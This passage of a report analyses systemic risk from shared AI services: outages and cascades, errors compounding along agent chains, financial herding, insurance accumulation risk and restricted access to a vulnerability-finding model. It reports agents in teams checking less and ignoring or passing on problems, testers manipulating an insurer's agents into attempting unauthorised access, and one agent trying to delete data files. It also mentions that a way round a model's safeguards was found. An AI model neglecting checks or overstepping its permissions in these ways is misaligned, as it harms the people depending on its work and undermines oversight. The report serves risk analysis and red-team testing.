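Claude had 39 of the 51 recent disruption days, compared with seven for Gemini, three for Copilot and two for ChatGPT. Claude's count is high partly because of how Ookla defined a disruption day. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period. If a service's median is 20 reports a day, any day with more than 200 reports counts as a disruption day. If its number of users then grew tenfold, ordinary complaints alone could bring the daily total close to 200.

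The same definition can understate problems at a service that always gets many complaints. ChatGPT had four of the five largest disruption days, including one with about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but that day counts the same as a day with 201 reports at a smaller service. However, ChatGPT's median was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, which suggests it had become more reliable.

The figures also don't show how often services failed together. The total rises by three whether three services have trouble on one day or one service has trouble on three days. Ookla's data is good evidence that more people had problems with AI services, especially Claude, but it gives little indication of whether failures had begun to spread from one service to another.

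### How far earlier failures reached

The best-known recent failure of shared software, which did not involve AI, happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's main customers were large organisations, so the failure disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres around the world.

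CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed did so again whenever they restarted and couldn't download a correction. Staff often had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file by hand, and many encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours of work. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows software was running again by 25 July.

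The crashes had a common cause, but some of the later disruption was a cascade. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most other airlines recovered sooner. After Delta's computers restarted, its system for matching crews to flights couldn't keep up with the backlog of changes.

A cloud outage the following year spread in much the same way. Tauschek describes how, on 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automated address system left the address of an important database blank in one region, so software that needed the database could no longer find it. The failure spread to the services that start new servers, balance traffic and check users' identities, and from there to customers such as ChatGPT, Snapchat and Slack.

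Amazon's database recovered before the services that relied on it. Backlogs and unstable automatic health checks prolonged the disruption, which lasted more than 14 hours. A company that bought AI from OpenAI could therefore lose access to it because of a failure in a database the company didn't know it depended on.

A customer's second vendor may depend on its first. In June 2025, a faulty update spread across Google Cloud within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare also lost several services, including one that runs AI models, because it stored some data with an outside provider that failed during the Google outage. A customer using both companies might have assumed they would not fail together.

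Failures can also disable the tools for responding to them. When Amazon's storage service failed in 2017, staff couldn't update the public status page because the console for doing so depended on the same service. Recovery took more than four hours, partly because nobody had fully restarted some of the systems for years. Netflix, an Amazon customer, stayed up because its engineers had designed it to keep running when parts of the cloud failed.

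### What AI agents add

An agent that makes a mistake but keeps running can do more harm than a chatbot outage, which users notice, because other agents may treat the mistake as fact. Suppose one agent in a hospital compiles a patient's medication list, another orders the drugs and a third plans the patient's discharge. If the first leaves out a blood thinner, the second doesn't order it and the third plans without it. Both have done their jobs correctly with the list they were given, so their logs contain no errors.

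Errors can build up along a chain of AI agents. If each of ten agents introduces an error 1% of the time and none corrects earlier errors, 9.6% of the final results are wrong. If each agent catches half of the errors it receives, only about 2% are wrong. The 2% figure assumes that an error missed by one agent is no more likely to be missed by the next, which may not be true if the agents run on similar models.

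Agents also leave less time to stop a mistake. A hospital that produces 500 medication lists a day will have produced 125 by the time staff find a fault six hours after it began. Staff may be able to withdraw all 125 if doctors don't use them until the next morning's round. But if other agents act on each list within a minute, nearly all the resulting orders will already have gone out.

An outage can also do damage by interrupting an agent halfway through a task. Tauschek points out that one failed request may represent minutes of work and several partly completed changes. If the agent restarts the task, it could order the same drug twice, but if it doesn't, it could leave a patient with half an order.

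Adding more agents to check the work doesn't always help. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues examined why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs when people assume that someone else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

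Less careful checking can cancel the benefit of extra checkers. Three independent agents that each catch 90% of errors together miss 0.1%. If each checks less carefully because the others are there and catches only 40%, together they miss 21.6%, more than twice the 10% that one careful agent would miss.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably solve the problem. Naming one agent as the safety lead did help, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. But a team with a named lead depends heavily on that one agent's judgement. A hospital would still want a person to check any decision that could kill someone.

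### Fallbacks, isolation and manual work

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, a reliable fallback runs on different infrastructure, has been tested beforehand and requires no code changes. Many companies that had two AI suppliers on 3 September would have had their fallback on the same infrastructure without knowing it. Tauschek therefore recommends recording everything each important use of AI depends on, including the cloud region, the network and the service that checks passwords.

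Ticong suggests testing a fallback by temporarily removing the main model. Staff should be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for engineers. The test takes up working time, and a company also has to keep the second supplier's contract and capacity active when it doesn't need them.

Cornelißen considers running a model on a company's own hardware the most independent option, and thinks fairly small models are good enough for summaries and most everyday work. But hosted models are stronger and cheaper to start with, and Cornelißen doesn't think a three-hour outage justifies rebuilding everything. Claude was recently down for 13 hours in 90 days, a rate of about 53 hours a year. If each hour costs a firm $1,000, that downtime costs about $53,000 a year, so a fallback costing $20,000 a year might be worth buying, but one costing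 $100,000 isn't. A hospital also has to count harm to patients.

Isolation keeps a failure from reaching other systems. One common method is a circuit breaker, software that temporarily stops sending requests to a failing service instead of repeating them. Queues hold requests that can wait, and limits on each customer's traffic keep a sudden rush from overwhelming a healthy provider. For agents, Tauschek recommends saving progress at checkpoints and designing actions so that repeating them has no further effect. An agent could then resend a drug order without the patient getting two doses. These measures can slow a service or cause it to refuse some users, even when it could have handled the load.

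Developers can also limit the reach of a bad update by releasing it in stages. If CrowdStrike had stopped after sending its update to 1% of the machines it eventually disabled, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company began releasing such updates in stages after the failure. But a security update often protects against an attack already under way, so customers who receive it last remain exposed for longer.

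Manual work is the fallback least likely to share a fault with the AI, but it takes many people. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to compile a medication list from the original records, 500 lists take about 42 hours, or more than five eight-hour shifts. A hospital that can't spare that many pharmacists could have one of them do the 50 riskiest lists in just over four hours, and postpone the others where it is safe to wait. The pharmacists would need copies of the records that they can open without the failed system, and regular practice at a job the AI normally does.

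## Joint failures in finance and insurance

A bank may fail within a day if all its customers want their money back. Banks also lend to one another and own similar assets, so regulators have long had to plan for many of them failing together. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examine what AI adds to this danger. They wrote it as part of the committee of scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system.

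### Five sources of systemic risk

Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk in finance to five sources, all of which existed before AI.

| Source | What it means | How AI can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | An institution owes money that people can withdraw at once, but owns assets it can't sell quickly | Opaque models can hide a flaw, and its discovery can start a run |
| Common exposure | Many institutions would lose money from the same event | Uniform models lead institutions to buy similar assets, and speed makes them react together |
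| Interconnectedness | One institution's losses cause losses at others | A dominant AI supplier becomes a hub for many institutions, and opaque systems hide the links between them |
| Lack of substitutability | Very few suppliers provide a critical service | Concentration leaves few alternatives, and speed leaves little time to switch |
| Leverage | Institutions invest borrowed money, which magnifies gains and losses | Uniform, fast reactions strengthen both booms and busts |

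Hidden links between the American insurer AIG and many other institutions made the 2008 financial crisis worse. Even the companies AIG dealt with couldn't see most of these links, and they rushed to close their positions when it got into difficulty. AI could also hide exposures, either because people can't interpret a system or because someone uses it to conceal what they are doing. People also lose trust faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing either make a mistake, so many users might abandon a flawed model at the same time.

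Cecchetti and colleagues say that the difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five sources, and that concentration and uniformity contribute to four each. These counts don't show how large the effects are. Finance was already fairly uniform. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four companies have more than half of the market for financial risk software.

### From a model error to forced sales

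Suppose 20 investment funds each own $10 billion of the same bonds. Each fund put in $1 billion of its own money and borrowed the other $9 billion, and its lenders won't let its assets exceed ten times its own money. The funds all chose these bonds because they use the same AI model, which doesn't account for a weakness in the bonds. Then an analyst finds the error, and the price of the bonds falls by 2%.

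Each fund has now lost $0.2 billion. It has $0.8 billion of its own money and $9.8 billion of bonds, so it must sell $1.8 billion of bonds to get back to the limit. Together the funds sell $36 billion. If every $20 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by another 1.8%, which causes new losses and more sales.

| Stage | Fall from the previous price | Each fund's own money afterwards | Bonds each fund must then sell |
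|---|---|---|---|
| The error becomes known | 2.0% | $0.80 billion | $1.80 billion |
| After the first sales | 1.8% | $0.66 billion | $1.30 billion |
| After the second sales | 1.3% | $0.57 billion | $0.77 billion |
| After the third sales | 0.8% | $0.53 billion | $0.39 billion |
| After all later sales | 0.7% | $0.49 billion | None |

The price ends up about 6.4% lower, and each fund has lost 51% of its own money. The error itself cost each fund only 20%, and the forced sales caused the rest of the loss. If only four of the funds had owned the bonds, the price would have fallen by 2.4% and each would have lost 23%.

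Faster selling makes the outcome worse. When people sell the bonds over several weeks, other investors have time to notice the low price and buy. If software sells them within minutes, fewer buyers are ready and each sale lowers the price more. Frightened lenders might also demand their money back from funds that were still within the limit, and a liquidity mismatch would force those funds to sell too.

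Regulators can reduce this damage without knowing anything about the model. If each fund had to put up $2 billion of its own money for the same bonds, which would limit its holdings to five times that amount, it would lose 15% of its own money instead of 51%. However, the funds would earn less on their money in good years and might invest less.

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that the existing tools of financial regulation can handle AI with some adjustments. They suggest revising capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening the circuit breakers that pause trading, and labelling financial products that use AI. But most existing tools apply to banks, so they would do less about funds like those in the example. Financial regulators also have no authority over AI developers, and most developers that European institutions rely on are outside the EU.

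### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, software caused a sudden fall in American share prices. It began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the share prices of 500 large companies. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

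High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. The contracts lost more than 5% of their value in under five minutes, and the fall spread to individual shares. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m., roughly half an hour after the program started selling.

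Flash crashes have so far done little damage to the financial system, as Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions lost money. They worry that AI will bring the same speed to parts of finance where people still make the decisions.

The 2010 crash reversed quickly because nothing had happened to the companies themselves, so buyers returned as soon as they saw the low prices. In the bond example, the first 2% of the fall would be permanent, because the bonds were worth less than the model had calculated. A pause in trading could prevent or reverse some of the remaining fall, but a later recovery wouldn't help a fund that had already sold at the lowest price.

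### What supervisors can see

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) surveyed its members in early 2025 about how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how much financial firms use AI, but their definitions of AI varied, and most of the firms' reporting was voluntary.

Only a few authorities collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. In some surveys, they asked firms to rank herding, in which investors all buy or sell at once, against other risks from AI. A single firm can hardly judge the risk of herding, because it doesn't know which models its competitors use. Each fund in the bond example could honestly report that it used an AI model and stayed within its borrowing limit. A supervisor would have to compare reports from all 20 funds to see the danger, and each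 fund would have to name both its model and its bonds.

At the time of the survey, financial institutions still seemed to make little use of generative AI in their critical functions. The FSB's consultation paper of June 2026 found that AI use in finance appeared to have accelerated since 2024. There was still little evidence of generative AI trading entirely by itself, but firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. Herding by such agents was therefore still mainly a future risk in mid-2026.

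The final version of that paper appeared on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recommends 12 voluntary practices, including testing systems regularly, keeping human oversight in proportion to the risk, and managing dependence on outside suppliers. In one case study, a large life insurance company found that testers could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

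Such tests can keep a dangerous agent out of an insurer's systems. But the practices mostly cover each institution's own use of AI, so all 20 funds could follow them carefully and still own the same bonds. Supervisors should prevent this, since they can compare institutions and test how they would behave together.

The Bank of England has started work of this kind. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, cautioned G20 governments about frontier AI in August (Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes an April letter in which the deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, disagreed with a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect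 the economy and markets. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* adds that it was working with other countries' authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn whether herding by these agents could make a crisis worse.

Breeden's letter described work in progress. The results will depend heavily on which agents the simulations include, because copies of one model are more likely to sell together than a mixture of models with different instructions. The Bank would need to know which models and instructions traders use, and few supervisors collect that information.

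In a later speech in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). The Bank said in its July stability report that rapid advances in AI had raised risks to the financial system, partly through cyberattacks and high share prices, but that British lenders remained resilient (AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026)).

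### How AI could make finance safer

AI can also help banks avoid losses. The FSB describes a large regional bank that uses machine learning to find small businesses whose cash flow is getting worse. In 2022, the bank identified more than 95% of its bad small-business loans at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. It offered help such as easier repayment terms, and more than 80% of the borrowers it had identified avoided default.

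These figures may be less impressive than they sound because they leave out false alarms. Suppose the bank has 10,000 loans, of which 300 would go bad without help. The model flags 285 of those, along with 5% of the 9,700 sound loans, which is 485. If 80% of the 770 flagged borrowers avoid default, that is 616 people, but 485 of them were never going to default, so the bank's help saved 131. That would still be a good result, since it is almost half of the 285 borrowers the model correctly flagged.

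Another bank runs an AI agent that looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them, which staff must approve. The agent contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. This use of AI carries little systemic risk, because if the agent misses a new kind of fraud, the loss doesn't force anyone to sell assets.

Warnings about borrowers are less straightforward. A bank that acts alone can give a struggling business more time to repay. But if five banks lend to the same business and all receive the warning, each has a reason to reduce its lending before the others do. The business could then fail because of the warning.

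Some researchers think AI will make markets work better because it processes information more accurately than people. Cecchetti and colleagues object that this argument assumes perfect markets, which don't exist, but they accept that AI may help institutions manage their own risks and prepare for rare events.

Both sides could be right about the bond example. Suppose the shared model makes its error once in 20 years, while each fund's own model would make a similar error every five years. With the shared model, each fund loses 51% of its own money every 20 years, or about 2.6% a year. With separate models, an average of four funds would make an error each year. Even if those four had all bought the same bonds, each would lose 23%, an average of about 4.7% a year for every fund. The funds therefore have good reason to adopt the shared model, because they lose less on average. But once in 20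 years they all lose half their own money at the same time, which also harms their lenders and borrowers.

### Accumulation risk

Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. They use the term accumulation risk for the danger that one event, such as a flood or earthquake, can cause losses for many customers at once. Insurers limit this risk by covering customers in many places. Covering customers in many countries gives less protection if those customers all use the same AI model.

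Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected number of losses is 10 a year, whether the losses are independent or always hit all 1,000 customers at once.

| | Independent losses | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of no losses in a year | Less than 0.01% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 losses in a year | About 0.15% | 1% |
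| Cost in the worst plausible year | A little over $20 million | $1 billion |

The insurer has to keep enough money available for a bad year, and investors want a return on that money. Suppose they want 5% a year on everything beyond the expected claims. If customers' losses are independent, an insurer that keeps $20 million available pays investors $0.5 million a year, so a policy costs about $10,500. If all the customers have losses at the same time, the insurer has to keep $1 billion and pay investors $49.5 million a year, so a policy costs about $59,500, although the average customer's risk is the same.

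Past claims may not reveal whether an insurer's customers could all suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Each year, each customer has a 0.9% chance of a separate loss, and there is also a 0.1% chance of an event that hits all of them. The insurer will probably see about nine losses a year, much as it would if all the losses were independent. There is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without the shared event, and during that time the policies will look safe and slightly too expensive. Competitors may then cut their prices just because the shared event has not happened yet.

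### How insurers responded in 2026

In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, more than 90% of businesses thought they needed insurance against AI failures, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Interest was higher among heavy users of generative AI and businesses that had already had a serious incident. That could lead to adverse selection, with the riskiest businesses buying most of the cover.

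*KI beschäftigt Versicherer mit Forderungen in Millionenhöhe* (Netzwoche, 2026) reports an analysis by the insurer Allianz Commercial, which found that AI-related claims had already reached sums in the millions. Allianz expects many more such claims. It is often hard to prove whether AI caused a loss or made it worse.

Insurers could respond by excluding AI from their policies. However, most of those in an August Reuters report, including QBE, MSIG and Beazley, hadn't done so and were mainly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Clearer wording helps customers, who might otherwise discover only after a loss that they weren't covered. It also helps insurers estimate how much they could owe if one model failed everywhere.

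In November, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study, based on interviews with 50 people between July and September, of AI losses that could hit many companies together. According to Cueto, the study covers both disruptions at a shared supplier and similar mistakes by systems that only look unrelated. Such mistakes may cause no outage, so insurers might notice them only as a pattern of complaints and lawsuits at separate companies.

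The study sorts AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread.

| Zone | Kind of risk | An invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited and understandable | A shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund by mistake |
| 2 | A clear cause that can affect many companies | A popular model is unavailable for a week |
| 3 | An error that is hard to explain, with unclear liability | An agent orders the wrong parts after talking to other firms' agents |
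| 4 | Systemic, with causes and size that are hard to determine in advance | Many models fail in related ways and markets fall |

Existing policies can in principle cover risks in the first zone. A risk can move between zones as more companies adopt AI or get better at recovering from its failures. The study advises companies to limit what their AI systems may do, trace their dependencies and test their fallbacks. It also names warning signs that AI risk is becoming uninsurable, such as rising premiums, lower limits on cover, more exclusions and demands for more documentation.

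Zurich executives made up 36 of the 50 people interviewed, so the study mainly records what one insurer's managers think. It doesn't estimate how likely any of these losses is. Insurers also have a commercial interest, since concern about AI helps them sell policies. Chubb's sales leaflet *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns that many organisations carry "silent AI risk" without knowing it, meaning that gaps or vague wording in their policies could affect a claim. The warning may still be correct, but an insurer's refusal to cover a risk is more convincing evidence, because the insurer loses revenue by refusing.

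The Zurich study suggests that governments may have to share the cost of very large losses, as some do for natural disasters and terrorism. If the insurer in the shared-fate example pays the first $100 million and the government pays the other $900 million, the government's expected cost is $9 million a year. If the government charges the insurer that amount, a policy costs about $15,000 instead of $59,500. The policy is cheaper because a government can borrow after a disaster instead of keeping the money available beforehand.

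This arrangement would suit insurers, who could sell more policies and leave the worst losses to the state. If the government charged nothing for this cover, taxpayers would in effect pay $9,000 a year towards each policy, and companies would have less reason to avoid depending on the same model as everyone else. The government could charge more to companies that have no tested fallback, but it would need to know which models they rely on.

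## When a few firms can find flaws in everyone's software

A flaw in widely used software can let attackers into thousands of organisations in the same week, an example of what insurers call accumulation risk. In April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model that found such flaws faster than people could repair them, and limited its use to organisations it had selected. All three conditions were present, because Anthropic knew about flaws that the software's developers didn't, few other companies had a comparable model, and billions of people depended on the same programs.

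### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announcement (7 April 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

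Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, but outside testing also found a real advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The institute also found that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

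Epoch AI gathered about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. Both could be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills.

The model also overstated the severity of many flaws. By 22 May, it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reported 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these, according to the first progress report in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 91% were real, but only 62% were real and serious. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

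### Who knew, and who got access

The model became publicly known in March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had made public by mistake. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. US officials and important companies learned more before the April announcement, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting on the day of the announcement.

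Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

European officials had much less information. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported that some European regulators and executives felt "left in the dark" at international finance meetings in mid-April, while several large American banks were already working with the model. On 4 May, euro-area finance ministers discussed their lack of access. The Next Web reported that no European government had the model, although the British institute had tested it. It also reported that the White House was blocking Anthropic's plan to give about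 70 more organisations access. The European Commission had received a technical briefing, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*, but still couldn't check what Anthropic told it.

Access changed several times after that. The table draws on the original announcement and on Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

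| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, can join once they meet security requirements |
| 9 June | A few partners get a new version, Mythos 5, and the public gets Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to suspend both new models for everyone |
| 26 June to 1 July | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5, and then the public regains Fable 5 |
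| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but can't give it other instructions |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

The June expansion reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Ten days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, after learning of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for all customers, while its older models kept working.

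The latest version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is still available only to vetted organisations, but it costs much less. A scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million costs $1,200 at the new starting price, compared with $3,750 at Mythos Preview's list price. Getting permission is probably now a bigger obstacle than price for most organisations.

### Time to repair

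Restricting the model gave developers time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. An attacker may need only one flaw, while the developer has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, test it and get users to install it. Anthropic also argued in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

Users could benefit from Mythos Preview without having access to it. While testing it, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and those fixes protected everyone who installed that version.

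Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and organisations that maintain open-source projects, and they had repaired 75. Even if they made all 75 repairs in the six and a half weeks after the April announcement, they repaired about 12 a week. At that rate, repairing 3,900 flaws would take more than six years. To finish in six and a half months, they would have to repair about 140 a week.

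Anthropic expected the pace to increase, because developers usually get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes the details. It also thought it had missed some repairs. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Its $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, consists of credits for using Claude, which can pay for AI help with repairs but not for a volunteer's time.

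Schneier found it suspicious that so few flaws had been repaired and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But the public then had to trust the company's totals, which were also good publicity for it.

### A private firm chooses whom to protect

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have access to the model so that it didn't distort competition, as Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A company that can refuse such requests has some power over its customers' safety, even if it uses that power well.

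Anthropic chose the organisations in its June expansion because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is sensible when access is scarce, since one repair by a large supplier protects many customers, but it leaves out small organisations with unusual software. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations.

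Suppose a European bank has 100 serious flaws in its systems, 70 in products from large suppliers and 30 in software it wrote itself. If the suppliers have access to the model and the bank doesn't, the bank can still remove up to 70 flaws by installing updates. An American competitor with the same mix of flaws and access to the model can also start fixing the 30 in its own software. Giving suppliers access first can therefore help the European bank fix most of its flaws, but Nagel's complaint is fair for those in the bank's own software.

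It isn't clear that governments would choose more fairly. The White House delayed an expansion that could have helped foreign defenders, and after the June suspension some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work. A second supplier also helps, because an organisation that one company refuses can apply to the other. OpenAI has its own programme for vetted users. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners too.

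Restricting Mythos may still give defenders several months, but that time is valuable only if developers use it to repair their software. If restriction does give them that time, Uren (2026) overstated the case in June by arguing that advances in freely available models had made the debate over restriction irrelevant.

### How financial authorities responded

Financial authorities first tried to find out how serious the danger was. In April, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said there was no governance framework for such models. The European Banking Authority, however, could draw on its new power to supervise banks' key technology suppliers. Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026) reports that a German bank supervisor called for Europe to officially request access to the model.

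British institutions sounded more confident. On 22 April, a group convened by the Bank of England said the financial sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). But the group included financial institutions judging their own readiness, and it met only 15 days after the announcement.

By 19 May, Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reports that European banks still couldn't use the model. The Board could learn about the danger from the briefing, but the banks had to prepare for it without the model.

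In a letter to G20 governments published on 31 August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, said his most immediate concern was the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026). He wrote that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms use the same few outside providers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

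An attack on one provider could undermine confidence even in banks that it didn't affect. Customers rarely know which providers their bank uses, so they may withdraw money from unaffected banks too. Bailey also warned that investors were borrowing more to buy shares, which could worsen a fall in the market.

Bailey asked governments to prioritise the safe release and deployment of models, and asked financial firms to make sure they and their main suppliers could recover from attacks. According to Seers, Bailey warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

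Banks should also expect more flaws and faster updates, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026). Faster updates are risky too, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, so a serious flaw in it can expose much of the web. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to examine its code found two critical flaws and reported them. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

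News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. They accepted a small, planned disruption to reduce the chance of a much worse one.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by then, but only five days had passed, and a quiet break-in can take much longer to discover.

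The quick release of fixes probably did most to contain the damage. The people who found the flaws reported them instead of exploiting them, and one group of developers could fix the code for everyone. Limiting access gave some websites more time to install the fix. It is hard to say how much each step helped, because attackers may also have needed longer than people feared to exploit the flaws on real websites.

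A fix protects only the sites that install it. In July, the developers of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, forced automatic updates to fix a critical flaw, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher found the flaw, reports that millions of sites still remained vulnerable. Paying customers also got protection sooner. Searchlight gave its customers a warning and temporary protection two days before the public announcement. Wordfence gave paying customers extra protection on the day of the fix, while users of its free version had to wait 30 days.

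### What attackers have gained so far

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reports that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

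Lower costs can make many more attacks profitable even if attackers learn nothing new. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and brings the attacker $5,000, so the average attempt brings in $5. If each attempt costs $10, the attacker loses money. If it costs $1, the attacker makes an average profit of $4 per attempt, and it pays to attack almost anyone. If better security then prevents nine in ten of the successful attacks, the average attempt brings in $0.50, which is less than it costs.

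Attackers will also get better models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. Raschka and Mozilla found a shorter gap of three or four months for general capability, though the methods differed. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a cyber gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

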